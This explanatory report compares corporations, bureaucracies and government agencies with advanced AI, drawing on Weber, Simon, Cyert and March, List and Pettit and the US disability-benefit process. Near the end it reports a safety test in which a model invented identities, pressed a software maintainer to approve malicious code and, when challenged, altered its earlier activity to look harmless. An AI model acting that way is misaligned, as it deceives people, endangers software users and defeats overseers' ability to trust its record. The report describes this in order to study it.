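# Corporations, bureaucracies and government agencies compared with advanced AI

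## The argument and where it comes from

Companies, ministries, armies and other large organisations make decisions that no single member makes alone. Writers have compared them with machines since the seventeenth century. In the past fifteen years or so, some have compared them with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought. On this view, a corporation or government department is already an artificial decision system made up of rules, files and people, and a very capable AI would be a system of the same kind with fewer people in it.

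The comparison matters in practice because nobody has long experience of living with very capable AI, while people have lived with modern states for some four centuries and with modern companies for about two. They know a good deal about how both go wrong and what restrains them. How much of that knowledge applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles these institutions.

### A claim for disability benefit

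In the United States, workers who can no longer earn a living because of poor health can apply for Social Security Disability Insurance, a federal benefit. Staff at a local field office first check whether applicants have paid in for long enough (usually 40 quarterly credits, half of them from the past ten years) and whether they still earn too much. In 2026 the earnings limit for most people is $1,690 a month, according to Quikaid's *What Process Does Social Security Use To Evaluate Disability Claims?*, a commercial guide for applicants. Anyone who earns more is refused, whatever the medical evidence.

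The field office forwards the remaining files to a state office, where a computer program assigns each one to an examiner. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) interviewed the managers of twelve such offices for *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*. Nearly every case went to whichever examiner was available. The managers called this system "round robin" or "next in line", and it makes sense only if examiners are supposed to be equally good.

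The examiner then follows a fixed sequence, asking whether the impairment is severe and then whether it is on the official list of conditions that qualify by themselves. If it is not listed, the examiner estimates what the applicant can still do, physically and mentally, and asks whether that is enough for the applicant's old job. The last question is whether the applicant could do some other job, and much of the answer comes from printed tables. The Social Security Administration explains in *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) that it introduced these tables, "the grids", in 1979 to make decisions more consistent. There is one table each for people who can manage sedentary, light and medium work. The examiner finds the row that fits the applicant's age, education and work experience, and reads the result from a column headed "Decision". The examiner does not look for vacancies, because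 the agency counted occupations when it wrote the tables. It found about 200 unskilled occupations that were sedentary, about 1,600 that were sedentary or light, and about 2,500 that were sedentary, light or medium.

The standard loosens in steps, at ages 45, 50 and 55, so two people with the same limitations and schooling can get opposite answers if one is just below one of those ages and the other has just reached it. In its instructions to staff, the Social Security Administration (2024) requires examiners to consider "borderline age" before they move to the last step. This restores a little of the judgement that the tables remove.

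Maestas and colleagues could measure how much the individual examiner matters because files were assigned almost at random. They estimate that for 23 per cent of people who applied in 2005 and 2006, the final result, appeals included, depended on which examiner first got the file. For the other 77 per cent the choice of examiner made no difference, though some of that agreement would arise under any system, since many cases are clear. Still, 23 per cent is a large share to leave to chance. Those applicants were disproportionately young, with low past earnings or mental impairments, and theirs may well be the cases that the forms capture least well. *Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* adds that states differ widely in the share of claims they allow, although all fifty use the same guidelines. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability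 insurance awards*, likewise concludes that rule-based assessment can reduce the variation between applicants but not eliminate it. For most applicants, however, the forms and rules settled the result, whichever official applied them.

### Terms

An *institution* here means a lasting organisation with roles and rules, such as a company, a ministry or an agency. The term excludes customs like marriage and also markets, although some of the writers discussed below group markets with institutions. A *bureaucracy* is an organisation that runs on fixed offices, written rules, files and a chain of command. Large firms fit this description as well as governments do, although people usually use the word only for government. An *agency* is a government body with a set task, like the Social Security Administration.

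A *corporation* is an institution that the law treats as one party, separate from its owners and staff. This makes it a *legal person*, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company doesn't need feelings or a conscience to be a legal person, so the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) finds the term misleading. He suggests "legal agent" instead in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*.

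A *procedure* is a rule for what anyone in a given role does with a given input. The grids are a good example. *Discretion* is a role-holder's freedom to depart from a rule or to choose how it applies. The *human parts* of an institution are the people who carry out its procedures, considered as components of it. This is a cold way to describe staff, and part of the dispute is whether it is accurate.

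Kuipers quotes a leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that defines an *agent* as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. That definition includes thermostats, so this report uses a stricter one, in which an agent forms representations of its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. An *AI agent* is an AI system that meets this stricter definition, such as a program that takes an assignment, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. A *group agent* is an organisation that meets it as a whole, separately from its members.

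*Strong AI* means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some philosophers use the phrase for the thesis that a computer could literally have a mind, but this report does not rely on that thesis. A *superintelligence* would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits what the people it affects want, or what a stated specification requires. The word comes from AI research, but a benefits agency can also be badly aligned with the statute it administers, with its claimants, or with both.

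### The argument in four premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Institutions reach decisions by procedure, much as machines do.
2. With this organisation, they pursue aims and outperform any of their members.
3. Their slowness and waste come mainly from their human parts.
4. A strong AI would do the same work with fewer such parts.

Conclusion: a strong AI is a more powerful kind of institution, and experience with institutions is a guide to it.

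In the disability programme, the grids illustrate premise 1. The programme also illustrates premise 2, because no examiner could run a national insurance scheme alone and the scheme carries on when any examiner leaves. A supporter of premise 3 would point to the files that wait on desks and to the 23 per cent whose benefit depended on chance. Under premise 4, software would read the medical evidence and find the right row in the table.

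Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how organisations work, which historians and philosophers can test. Premise 3 is a causal claim that is easy to accept without evidence. An office may be slow because of its staff, but also because of its rules, its budget or the number of people whose consent it needs. Premise 4 is a forecast. The conclusion combines two claims, that AI systems are akin to institutions and that experience with institutions can guide how we handle AI. A person could reject the first and still use auditors' methods to check an AI system. It is also possible to accept the first and doubt the second, on the view that an institution with hardly any people in it would behave unlike every institution so far.

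The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that the human parts contribute nothing that would be missed. Suppose an institution's people do it an amount of harm *c* through delay and error, and contribute a benefit *b* that its written procedures do not supply. Suppose the AI that replaces them supplies *b′* of that benefit. The replacement then improves the institution only if *c* is greater than *b* − *b′*. Premises 3 and 4 concern only *c*, so they establish the conclusion on their own only if *b* − *b′* is close to zero, either because the people added nothing to begin with or because the AI adds as much.

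The people probably added something. Even Kuipers, who regards corporations as intelligent agents, places most of a corporation's knowledge in the minds and skills of its members, and the rest in its databases and documents. But part of the difference between corporations and strong AI disappears by definition, because a strong AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work. It can contribute whatever an examiner contributes by reading a file well. Other contributions are harder to class as cognitive work, such as when a clerk refuses an unlawful order, an official has to answer in person for a decision, or a manager lives in the town that the factory pollutes.

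The missing premise also affects how useful the historical record is as a guide to AI, because every institution in that record had people in it. The record understates the danger of AI if those people kept their institutions from doing worse, but overstates it if they were the main source of the cruelty and corruption.

### History of the comparison

The idea predates the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, could not be said to have an artificial life. He then described the state as an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, with magistrates as its joints, counsellors as its memory, laws as its reason and will, and reward and punishment as the nerves that move each joint. Hobbes used the image to argue for the state, which he said people create for protection because they live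 in fear of one another without a common power over them. He also held that people are both its makers and its material, so his image did not cover an artificial man without human parts.

By the early twentieth century the comparison had become a claim about efficiency. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as machine production compares with non-mechanical production, and he called the official a "small cog". Weber was explaining why bureaucracy had spread, but there is some warning in his observation that the apparatus works for anyone who gains control of it, including an occupying army.

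Norbert Wiener made the comparison a moral complaint in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book of the early 1950s. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was replying to a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who in 1948 had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on whole populations and work out the most favourable decision. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to seize power by itself. He feared the people who might use it to control others, and politicians who might govern, even without a machine, by techniques just as indifferent to human beings. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings, he argued, they are elements of a machine, and it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He applied this description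 to government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations.

Wiener also worried about how machines would carry out our wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be just as literal, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. AI researchers would now call this an alignment problem. He thought a corporation was just as dangerous in both respects if it used people as cogs, which he saw as a sign that an organisation had already gone wrong. Weber, by contrast, thought a bureaucracy came closer to perfection as it removed personal feeling from its business.

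In 2012 Kuipers described companies in the modern vocabulary of AI. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and wanted people to focus instead on corporations, which are artificial agents that already exist, and on ways to hold them to their responsibilities. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross brought the idea to a wider public at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, where he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to some point between 1553 and 1844, when a British statute let people register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross did not expect human-like AI soon either, though both forecasts predate large language models. He warned about businesses that pursue revenue whatever else they make or sell. Boing Boing (2017), which counted the writer Ted Chiang among those who share the view,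 took the talk to mean that technology billionaires project onto computers a fear of the companies they nominally command.

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, groups the three together as inventions that process more information than a person can, partly to make the machines seem less strange. People once found bureaucracies and markets artificial and alienating too, he argues, and the feeling wore off. His larger aim is to learn how to govern the machines. He expects crises and then regulation, as happened with the older systems, and thinks that controlling machines that keep changing may have more in common with supervising junior officials than with testing ordinary equipment.

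The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) devotes a book, *The Handover*, to the comparison. He writes that for hundreds of years people have been building artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, namely states and corporations such as the UK, BP, India and Amazon. They helped to bring two centuries of economic growth and a doubling of life expectancy. Runciman calls this the "First Singularity", after the futurists' term for a coming moment when machines change what it is to be human. He does not count ancient Rome as a robot, though it was powerful, because it could not easily be transplanted, whereas the modern state and the modern company can be replicated. Much the same blueprint has worked in Denmark and in South Korea, which suggests that such organisations can function regardless of the people they have to work with. He also remarks that copying has often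 looked easier than it is, which counts against this suggestion. If a blueprint fails abroad, something besides the written procedures must have helped it work at home.

Runciman concedes that states and corporations are not purely mechanical, because they are partly made up of people. He draws lessons from their history and also gives a warning. States and corporations had the power to get AI built, so AI is arriving in a world they dominate, and he asks what happens if all three cooperate and disregard human beings. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Blake Smith draws the practical lesson that states and corporations are also the best available means of restraining AI, so people will have to repair their relationship with them first.

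The comparison remains in use. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 essay, takes up Danzig's grouping, and *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with markets and state bureaucracies as systems that process information for whole societies. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, a September 2025 post, the economist Brad DeLong extends the list of "slow-AI" systems to democracies, ideologies and professions. He is less confident than Danzig that the discomfort wears off, because the newest systems are no longer slow and the impersonality and scale that make all these systems powerful also make them terrifying to the people caught in them.

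## How procedures turn people into a decision system

Where institutions reach decisions by procedure much as machines do, as Premise 1 holds, anyone who knows the procedure and the facts of a case can work out the result without knowing which official will handle it. This was true for most applicants in the disability programme. Weber's account of bureaucracy explains how an organisation of several thousand different people can make such predictable decisions.

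### Weber's model of the office

Weber listed the features he found in modern government departments and large private firms. The list describes what he called an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare with real offices, which are always messier. Each feature removes a way the official's own character could affect the result.

Rules give each office a fixed area of responsibility, so the type of case determines who handles it, and applicants cannot choose a friendlier official. The offices form a hierarchy in which superiors can review and reverse their subordinates' decisions, so eccentric rulings tend not to last. Because officials work from written files, a successor can start from the same facts, whereas a king's trusted adviser took his knowledge with him when he died. Officials qualify by training and examination, so two people in the same post have learned to handle a case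 in the same way. They work full time for a salary and do not own their posts or live on fees from the public, as many officials once did, so they earn the same whichever way they decide. General rules cover whole classes of cases, and officials who have learned them can decide each case without asking the ruler what he wants.

Danzig quotes Weber's stark remark that the result is individuals who obey an order and set aside their own judgement of whether it is rational or moral. Even then, a clerk who never asks whether a rule is right must still work out whether it applies to a particular case.

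### Simon and the good-enough decision

Weber's features explain why an office is consistent, but not how it handles a problem too big for any one person in it. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, worked on that question from the 1940s. The economics of his day assumed that people know all their options and weigh them perfectly. *Decision making in Economics* (2020) explains that, on this assumption, people and firms continue an activity until the cost of doing a little more equals the benefit. Simon saw little evidence that anyone decides this way. People have what he called bounded rationality. They try to choose well, but their knowledge and ability to calculate are limited, so they "satisfice", meaning they look only until they find an option that is good enough.

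Satisficing can save a lot of work. Suppose each option has a probability *p* of being good enough, independently of the others. Someone who satisfices will look at about 1/*p* options on average, however many exist. If one supplier in ten is acceptable, a satisficing buyer can expect to contact ten, while a buyer who insists on the best must contact all 5,000. But the satisficing buyer will usually miss the best supplier, and somebody has to decide beforehand what "acceptable" means.

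An organisation saves more work by dividing the problem. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon described a decision as a conclusion that a person draws from premises, many of which the organisation supplies. A disability examiner takes it as given that age, schooling and past work matter, and that the economy has enough sedentary jobs of a certain kind. The staff who counted the occupations never had to meet an applicant, and nobody in the agency has the whole problem in mind. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, builds on Simon and describes institutions as arrangements that direct attention and gather knowledge across many limited minds.

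Simon applied the same idea to computers. The computer scientist Terry Winograd recounts in *Thinking Machines* (1991) how satisficing became "heuristic search" in the AI of the 1950s and 1960s. A chess program of that period could not examine every sequence of moves, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. It generated possibilities one after another, used rules of thumb to choose which to pursue, and stopped when one passed a set test.

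So an office and an early AI program look alike on paper partly because Simon described both with the same theory. The resemblance is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it may appear, since one theory can fit two things that differ in most other ways. Simon and his colleagues also did not think of employees as machine parts. He worked with Richard Cyert and James March at Carnegie Tech's business school. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, traces the school's outlook to Robert Doherty, the institute's president, who wanted to break with a mechanical-engineering view of business education. In March and Simon's own theory, set out in *Organizations* (1958), employees search, interpret and bargain. They rejected an older management theory, which they called the "machine model", that treated employees as passive instruments.

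### A department store's prices

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March studied one department of a large store and turned its habits into a computer model to test how closely a set of rules could predict a real business's decisions.

The department had to estimate its sales six months ahead, and five rules describe how it did so. To estimate the six-month total, it took last year's sales for the same months and subtracted half of its sales in the last month of the half-year just ended. If last year's sales were $120,000 and that month's sales were $20,000, the estimate would be $110,000. For the spring months, the department copied last year's weekly sales but lined them up with Easter, and for August and September it lined them up with the opening of the public schools. For May, June and the last three months of the year, it repeated last year's figures. For January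 and July, it halved last year's figures and rounded to the nearest $100.

This crude arithmetic served a purpose. Within limits, the department faced no penalty for guessing low. If it guessed high, it could be criticized for falling short, and perhaps also for requesting funds it could not use. Cyert and March conclude that its estimates therefore tended to be low, and the subtraction in the rule for the total does lower the estimate.

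The pricing rules were just as simple. For a standard item, the model divided the cost by 0.6, which leaves the store 40 per cent of the selling price, and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $6.00 would sell for $9.95. Other rules covered imports, goods that no competitor stocked, and sales and markdowns. To test the rules for ordinary prices, the researchers drew a random sample of 197 invoices and gave the model the cost and type of each item. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the store's price to the penny. The model got 188 right, or 95 per cent. On markdowns, where a buyer has to react to goods that are not selling, it got 140 out of 159, or 88 per cent.

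For decisions like these, premise 1 holds very well. The model predicted prices without any information about the buyer's mood, experience or name. But Cyert and March had drawn up the rules by watching the same department, so the test shows only that this department was regular. Most of the hard choices had also been made before the model was applied. Someone had already picked the goods, bargained over their cost and settled on a margin of 40 per cent. And a prediction counted as correct if it matched the price the store charged, even if another price would have earned more.

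Later research suggests that this regularity is common but has limits. Levitt and March (1988) treat it as a classical observation that behaviour in organisations is based on routines, and that people act on what seems appropriate or legitimate in their position. *When Truces Collapse* followed a set of price-adjustment routines over time and found that major price changes exposed hidden conflicts over information and interests. On this view, a pricing rule is partly a truce between people who want different prices. The rule predicts the price well while the truce lasts. After a large shock, people may start to fight over the rule itself, and then an outsider who knows only the rule can no longer predict the price.

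### Narrow inputs and lost detail

The store's pricing model could be short because it needed only an item's cost and type. Danzig bases his comparison of bureaucracies, markets and machine-learning systems on this kind of reduction. He argues that all three begin by reducing the world to a few standard inputs, such as ticked boxes, prices or pixels, and then look for patterns in them. This makes them fast and precise, but Danzig thinks it also explains much of the anger they cause. Although people complain that they cannot understand these systems, he thinks they mainly resent not being understood.

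Danzig also calls markets, bureaucracies and AI "correlative", meaning that they detect which things go together without grasping why. A falling barometer, for example, goes with rain but does not cause it. Kepler discovered that the planets move in ellipses some two-thirds of a century before Newton explained the reason. Danzig thought that markets, the lower levels of bureaucracies and AI could find patterns like Kepler's but not explain them. He thought supervisors higher up in a bureaucracy could add some understanding of causes, but AI could not, because when he published the paper in January 2022 he regarded insight into causation as an exclusively human power.

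Many experts then took the same view of deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on data that underlies most modern AI. Later systems have made that view outdated. An AI agent debugging a program will change one line and run the program again to see whether the fault has gone, which is how an engineer tells a cause from a coincidence. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which takes more than finding correlations. Training still consists largely of fitting a function to data, as the experts Danzig quotes said, but this turned out to be a poor guide to what a trained system can do. The point about narrow inputs has held up better, though AI and offices now differ more here too, because a language model can read an applicant's whole letter, while an office's form has room only for a tick.

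The Knight Institute essay calls this kind of reduction "coarse-graining", a term from the science of complex systems for a summary that keeps a few important features of something and discards the rest. Macaques rely on one when they exchange signals of submission, which let each animal judge who would win a fight without remembering every past fight. Modern societies need summaries that work for millions of strangers. The essay takes an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades to create a national market. A buyer could then order a quantity of some grade without inspecting it, which benefited honest traders on both sides.

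The owners of the grain elevators, who bought and stored farmers' crops, found a way to profit from the detail that the grades left out. Suppose the top grade requires 95 per cent purity. An owner buys one load at 98 per cent purity for the top price and an equal load at 92 per cent for a lower price. The owner then mixes them to get exactly 95 per cent and sells it all as top grade. The first farmer gets nothing for the extra three points of purity, and the second gets a lower price even though the grain is sold as top grade. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain.

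An inspector could apply the grades almost mechanically, but deciding where to draw the line between one grade and the next took judgment. The grades themselves included no rule for placing it, and the choice moved money from some people to others. The age limits in the disability grids are lines of the same kind.

### Discretion and the limits of rules

The strongest evidence against premise 1 comes from cases that the rules do not settle. Winograd gives an example from the "expert systems" of the 1980s, AI programs built from hand-written "if this, then that" rules. Under one such rule, if the plaintiff was negligent in using a product, the theory of contributory negligence applies. A lawyer would have many questions about whether the plaintiff was negligent, but the program only checks whether "negligent" is among its stored facts or follows from another rule. Somebody outside the program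 has to judge what counts as negligence. Programmers can add a rule that defines it, but the definition will also contain general words, and someone will have to judge whether those apply.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. These workers have too many cases, too little time and instructions that are often vague or contradictory, so they decide whom to spend time on, which offences to overlook and which applicants to believe. Lipsky argued that these choices and shortcuts together become the policy the public receives, which may be quite different from the written policy.

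Officials also adjust to one another. The Knight Institute essay quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1965 that explicit central coordination may be only a small part of the coordination that goes on, though it is the most visible part. The rest comes from people who notice what their colleagues are doing and adjust their own plans. According to the essay, Simon likewise held that officials at every level keep revising their aims, and weigh some that can't be measured on the same scale.

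Employees can show how much depends on such adjustments by no longer making them. In a work-to-rule strike, staff do exactly what the rulebook requires. American air traffic controllers did this in the summer of 1968, when their new union told them to keep aircraft as far apart as the official standards demanded. Long delays followed at the busiest airports. The controllers had broken no rule, but they had stopped using the judgement that normally kept traffic moving, which included letting aircraft fly closer together than the manual allowed.

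If an organisation were nothing but its written procedures, working to rule would have no effect. But the tactic doesn't prove that procedures are unimportant, because strikers look for the most obstructive reading of each rule, and a better manual would allow fewer such readings. A defender of premise 1 can also reply that the controllers' normal practice was an unwritten procedure. This is partly right. If every experienced controller would have reduced the distance between the same two aircraft, the habit belongs to the role and counts as a procedure. Lipsky's overworked officials also develop shared habits like this. But if everything officials do counted as procedure, the premise would be true by definition and uninformative. The reply fails wherever two competent officials would treat the same file differently, as disability examiners sometimes do.

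Winograd used the gap between rules and judgement to criticise AI. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a celebrated program that obeyed typed English commands about a world of toy blocks, but he later lost faith in that line of research. His essay, which began as a conference paper in 1987, likens the AI of its day to bureaucracy in its "rigidity, obtuseness, and inability to adapt to changing circumstances". He meant the comparison to show how limited AI was, whereas Stross and Runciman compare corporations with AI to show how powerful both are. Winograd also thought that AI and bureaucracy had real strengths, and he wanted designers to look for the jobs that suited them. His account of bureaucratic rules still holds, but his account of AI does not, because researchers have largely replaced hand-written rules with networks that learn from examples, and those networks can now carry on the everyday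 conversations that he said no machine could manage.

In a companion essay reprinted alongside Winograd's in 1995, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suggest that common sense may be know-how, a practised sense of what to do in a vast number of special cases. Officials may be using such know-how when the rules run out. Children who spend years playing with liquids and solids learn how these behave, but may never form a theory that anyone could write down. If an experienced examiner's judgement is like that, procedure does not explain it, and premise 1 is false of the decisions that depend on it. A machine might still acquire the same judgement, since a neural network also learns from cases. Discretion is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that institutions are machines than for the claim that AI could do their work.

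### Decisions that fit the premise

Premise 1 fits frequent decisions that arrive in a standard form and depend on criteria that nobody inside the organisation currently disputes. Pricing an ordinary item in the store was one such decision, and checking whether an applicant has paid into the disability fund for long enough is another. Most decisions that a large organisation makes in a week are probably of this kind.

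The premise fits less well where the file is ambiguous, because the result then depends partly on who reads it. It does not fit a situation that the rule-makers never imagined, or a choice between conflicting aims. Such cases are rarer, but they include the choices that produce the procedures. People had no table to consult when they chose the 40 per cent margin and the Chicago grades, or when they decided in 1979 to judge disability claims by table.

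## Whether an organisation has aims of its own

Premise 2 is that institutions pursue aims, and the argument works only if those aims are the institution's own. If "the company wants to expand" only means that its directors want to expand it, the company is their tool, and we can learn less from its history about artificial systems that have goals. The department store's pricing rules gave the same answer whoever applied them, but that doesn't show the store had an aim, because a vending machine is just as consistent and nobody thinks it has one.

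### Machines, agents, legal persons and conscious beings

People who argue about corporations often switch, without saying so, between four claims: that a corporation is a machine, an agent, a legal person or a conscious being. Any of these can be true of something without the others all being true. A watch is a machine but none of the others. A cat pursues goals and feels pain, but in most countries it cannot own property. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot make a contract, as Fourie (2026) points out in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A shell company that exists only to hold the title to a yacht is also a legal person, but it has no plans.

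A court can give a company rights without deciding whether it has a mind. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) did so in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, when it sided with a family-owned chain of craft shops that claimed religious freedom under a federal statute. The majority called corporate personhood a "legal fiction" whose purpose is to protect human beings, and said that corporations can do nothing apart from the people who own, run and work for them.

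Consciousness is a separate matter. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), the philosopher Christian List distinguishes awareness from experience. The FBI can be aware of a fact in the sense that the fact is on record, available to its investigators and able to affect what they do next. But List thinks that being the FBI probably doesn't feel like anything. He relies on integrated information theory, which he acknowledges is controversial. It ties experience to the kind of dense, fast feedback that mammals' brains have and organisations lack. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, and *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that groups could in principle integrate information closely enough to be conscious. Ordinary opinion seems closer to List's view. In a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse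 Prinz, which List cites, people were much more willing to say that a group intended something than that it felt something.

An organisation could thus have aims without having feelings. Kuipers takes this view of corporations and concludes that a company cannot feel the shame or guilt that restrains most people.

### Apple without Steve Jobs

Kuipers argues that a large corporation fits the textbook definition of an agent, and he describes how it reasons and acts. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. At other times, one person proposes a plan and colleagues check it against the company's goals and priorities. The corporation then spends money and signs contracts to carry out the plan.

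Kuipers argues that a company is a separate agent from the people in it, and points to Apple's removal of its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, Apple could not have fired him. Kuipers accepts that the removal can also be described as a political struggle among senior managers. He sees no conflict between the two descriptions, because a brain also settles on an action through competition, as neurons excite or inhibit their neighbours until one option prevails. He treats the separation as a matter of degree. A tiny company's agency is practically its founder's, while a company like Apple or GM is a different agent from even its most powerful member.

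The example proves that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the remaining directors and managers, who wanted him out of the way. (Strictly speaking, they took his division from him, and he resigned some months later.) When a club expels a man whom most of its members dislike, their dislike explains the expulsion without treating the club as a further agent. A case in which an organisation reaches a judgement that most of its members do not share would be better evidence.

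### The discursive dilemma

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit found such cases in a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives a version in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. He is legally liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he owed the victim a duty of care.

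| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he owe a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view in the bottom row is not, because it accepts both conditions for liability and denies that the defendant is liable. He is not liable if the court counts votes on liability itself, but he is liable if it counts votes on each condition and derives the verdict from the results. The same three opinions can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, so nobody can work out the court's judgement from them without knowing which procedure the court uses.

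The dilemma arises because only judge C accepts both premises. In general, if a fraction *a* of the members accept one premise and a fraction *b* accept the other, a fraction of at least *a* + *b* − 1 accept both. When more than three-quarters accept each premise, a majority must accept both, so the dilemma cannot occur. In the table, *a* and *b* are both two-thirds, which guarantees an overlap of only one-third. The pattern is not rare. If each judge decided each premise by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce it.

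When a group votes separately on three premises, it can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are considering a pay cut to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the cut is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the cut. But two of the three accept each premise, so voting on the premises would commit the company to the cut.

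A group could avoid this by always voting on the conclusion. Pettit replies that a group with a lasting purpose cannot keep doing so, because its old decisions become premises for its new ones. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else. Two of its three members may well vote yes, one having wanted to cut defence to pay for it and the other having wanted higher taxes. Each of them has a budget that adds up without borrowing, but the party would be committed to spending more on defence and everything else without raising taxes, which it could do only by borrowing.

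A political party whose majority votes contradict one another could insist on unanimity, but then it would seldom decide anything. It could tolerate the contradiction, but its actions would then work against each other and voters would ridicule it. It can sometimes withdraw an earlier promise, but if it did so every time, its promises would be worthless. Pettit concludes that the party needs a procedure that generally holds it to its past judgements, even when most members would now decide differently. He calls this "collectivizing" reason. He and List also proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers to several connected questions if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike, and settles each question only by the members' views on that question.

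The group's judgement still depends entirely on what its members say and on a rule that people adopted. But "the court holds that he is liable" does not necessarily mean "most of the judges think he is liable".

The group's independence is also fragile, because members can vote tactically. Judge A believes the defendant should not have to pay, but sees that a vote on the premises will make him pay. If A pretends to doubt that the defendant caused the harm, the majority on that premise disappears and the defendant does not have to pay. A procedure gives a group a view of its own only if its members vote honestly on the premises, or if past decisions bind them too tightly for tactical voting to work.

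### Group agents beside artificial ones

Pettit's argument concerns judgements, but an agent also has to act on them. List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent is defined only by how it works, so it may consist of nerve cells, circuits or people. He therefore describes organised groups as AI systems whose hardware is social. An important difference, he notes, is that a group agent is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them do, whereas an AI system may run with little human help once people have built and started it.

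Recent AI agents fit the definition more clearly than most of the systems List had in mind. Fourie describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, a cybersecurity task. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning what the model was trying to achieve.

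List offers the same sort of reason for believing in group agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as players with beliefs and goals, and scholars of international relations explain what the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War in the same way. He argues that if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has that property, as we do with gravity. Pedestrians in a street and workers who go on strike together are not group agents, because their individual aims fully explain what they do.

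This test can also count against an organisation. List concedes that a thermostat could pass for a very simple agent, with a belief about the temperature and a desire to change it, but he sees little point in saying so when a mechanical explanation is available. Cyert and March predicted the department store's prices with a model that included no aims, so a company doing that kind of work is like the thermostat. But aims help explain why a company bought a rival or closed a factory, which no pricing rule would predict. The decisions that best fit premise 1 are therefore poor evidence for premise 2.

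### Apparent intentions and divided members

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, deny that markets, bureaucracies or existing AI systems have anything that deserves to be called intention. They think talk about AI borrows from the old habit of speaking of nations, markets and government departments as if they were intelligent agents, friendly or hostile. In an earlier blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as having a "drive" to expand, but rejected "purpose" and "agenda" as too anthropomorphic.

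They are right about markets. Nobody in a market has the job of checking today's prices against last month's commitments, so a market has no counterpart to the procedure in Pettit's court. A ministry has a counterpart in its budget, legal advisers and rules of precedent, and grouping it with markets hides this difference. The Mythos 5 test makes it hard to deny that any AI system has intentions, unless "intention" means more than a goal that guides action.

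Some philosophers use "intention" in a stronger sense. According to Fourie's summary, Manuel Velasquez objects that only a conscious mind can literally have intentions. On his view, a corporation's acts begin with its members, and we ascribe intentions to the corporation itself only "as if" it had them, by analogy or because the law tells us to. If intention requires experience, Velasquez is probably right about companies. But the four-premise argument doesn't need intention in that sense, because a company that behaves in every respect as if it meant to drive out a competitor is just as dangerous to that competitor as one that does mean to.

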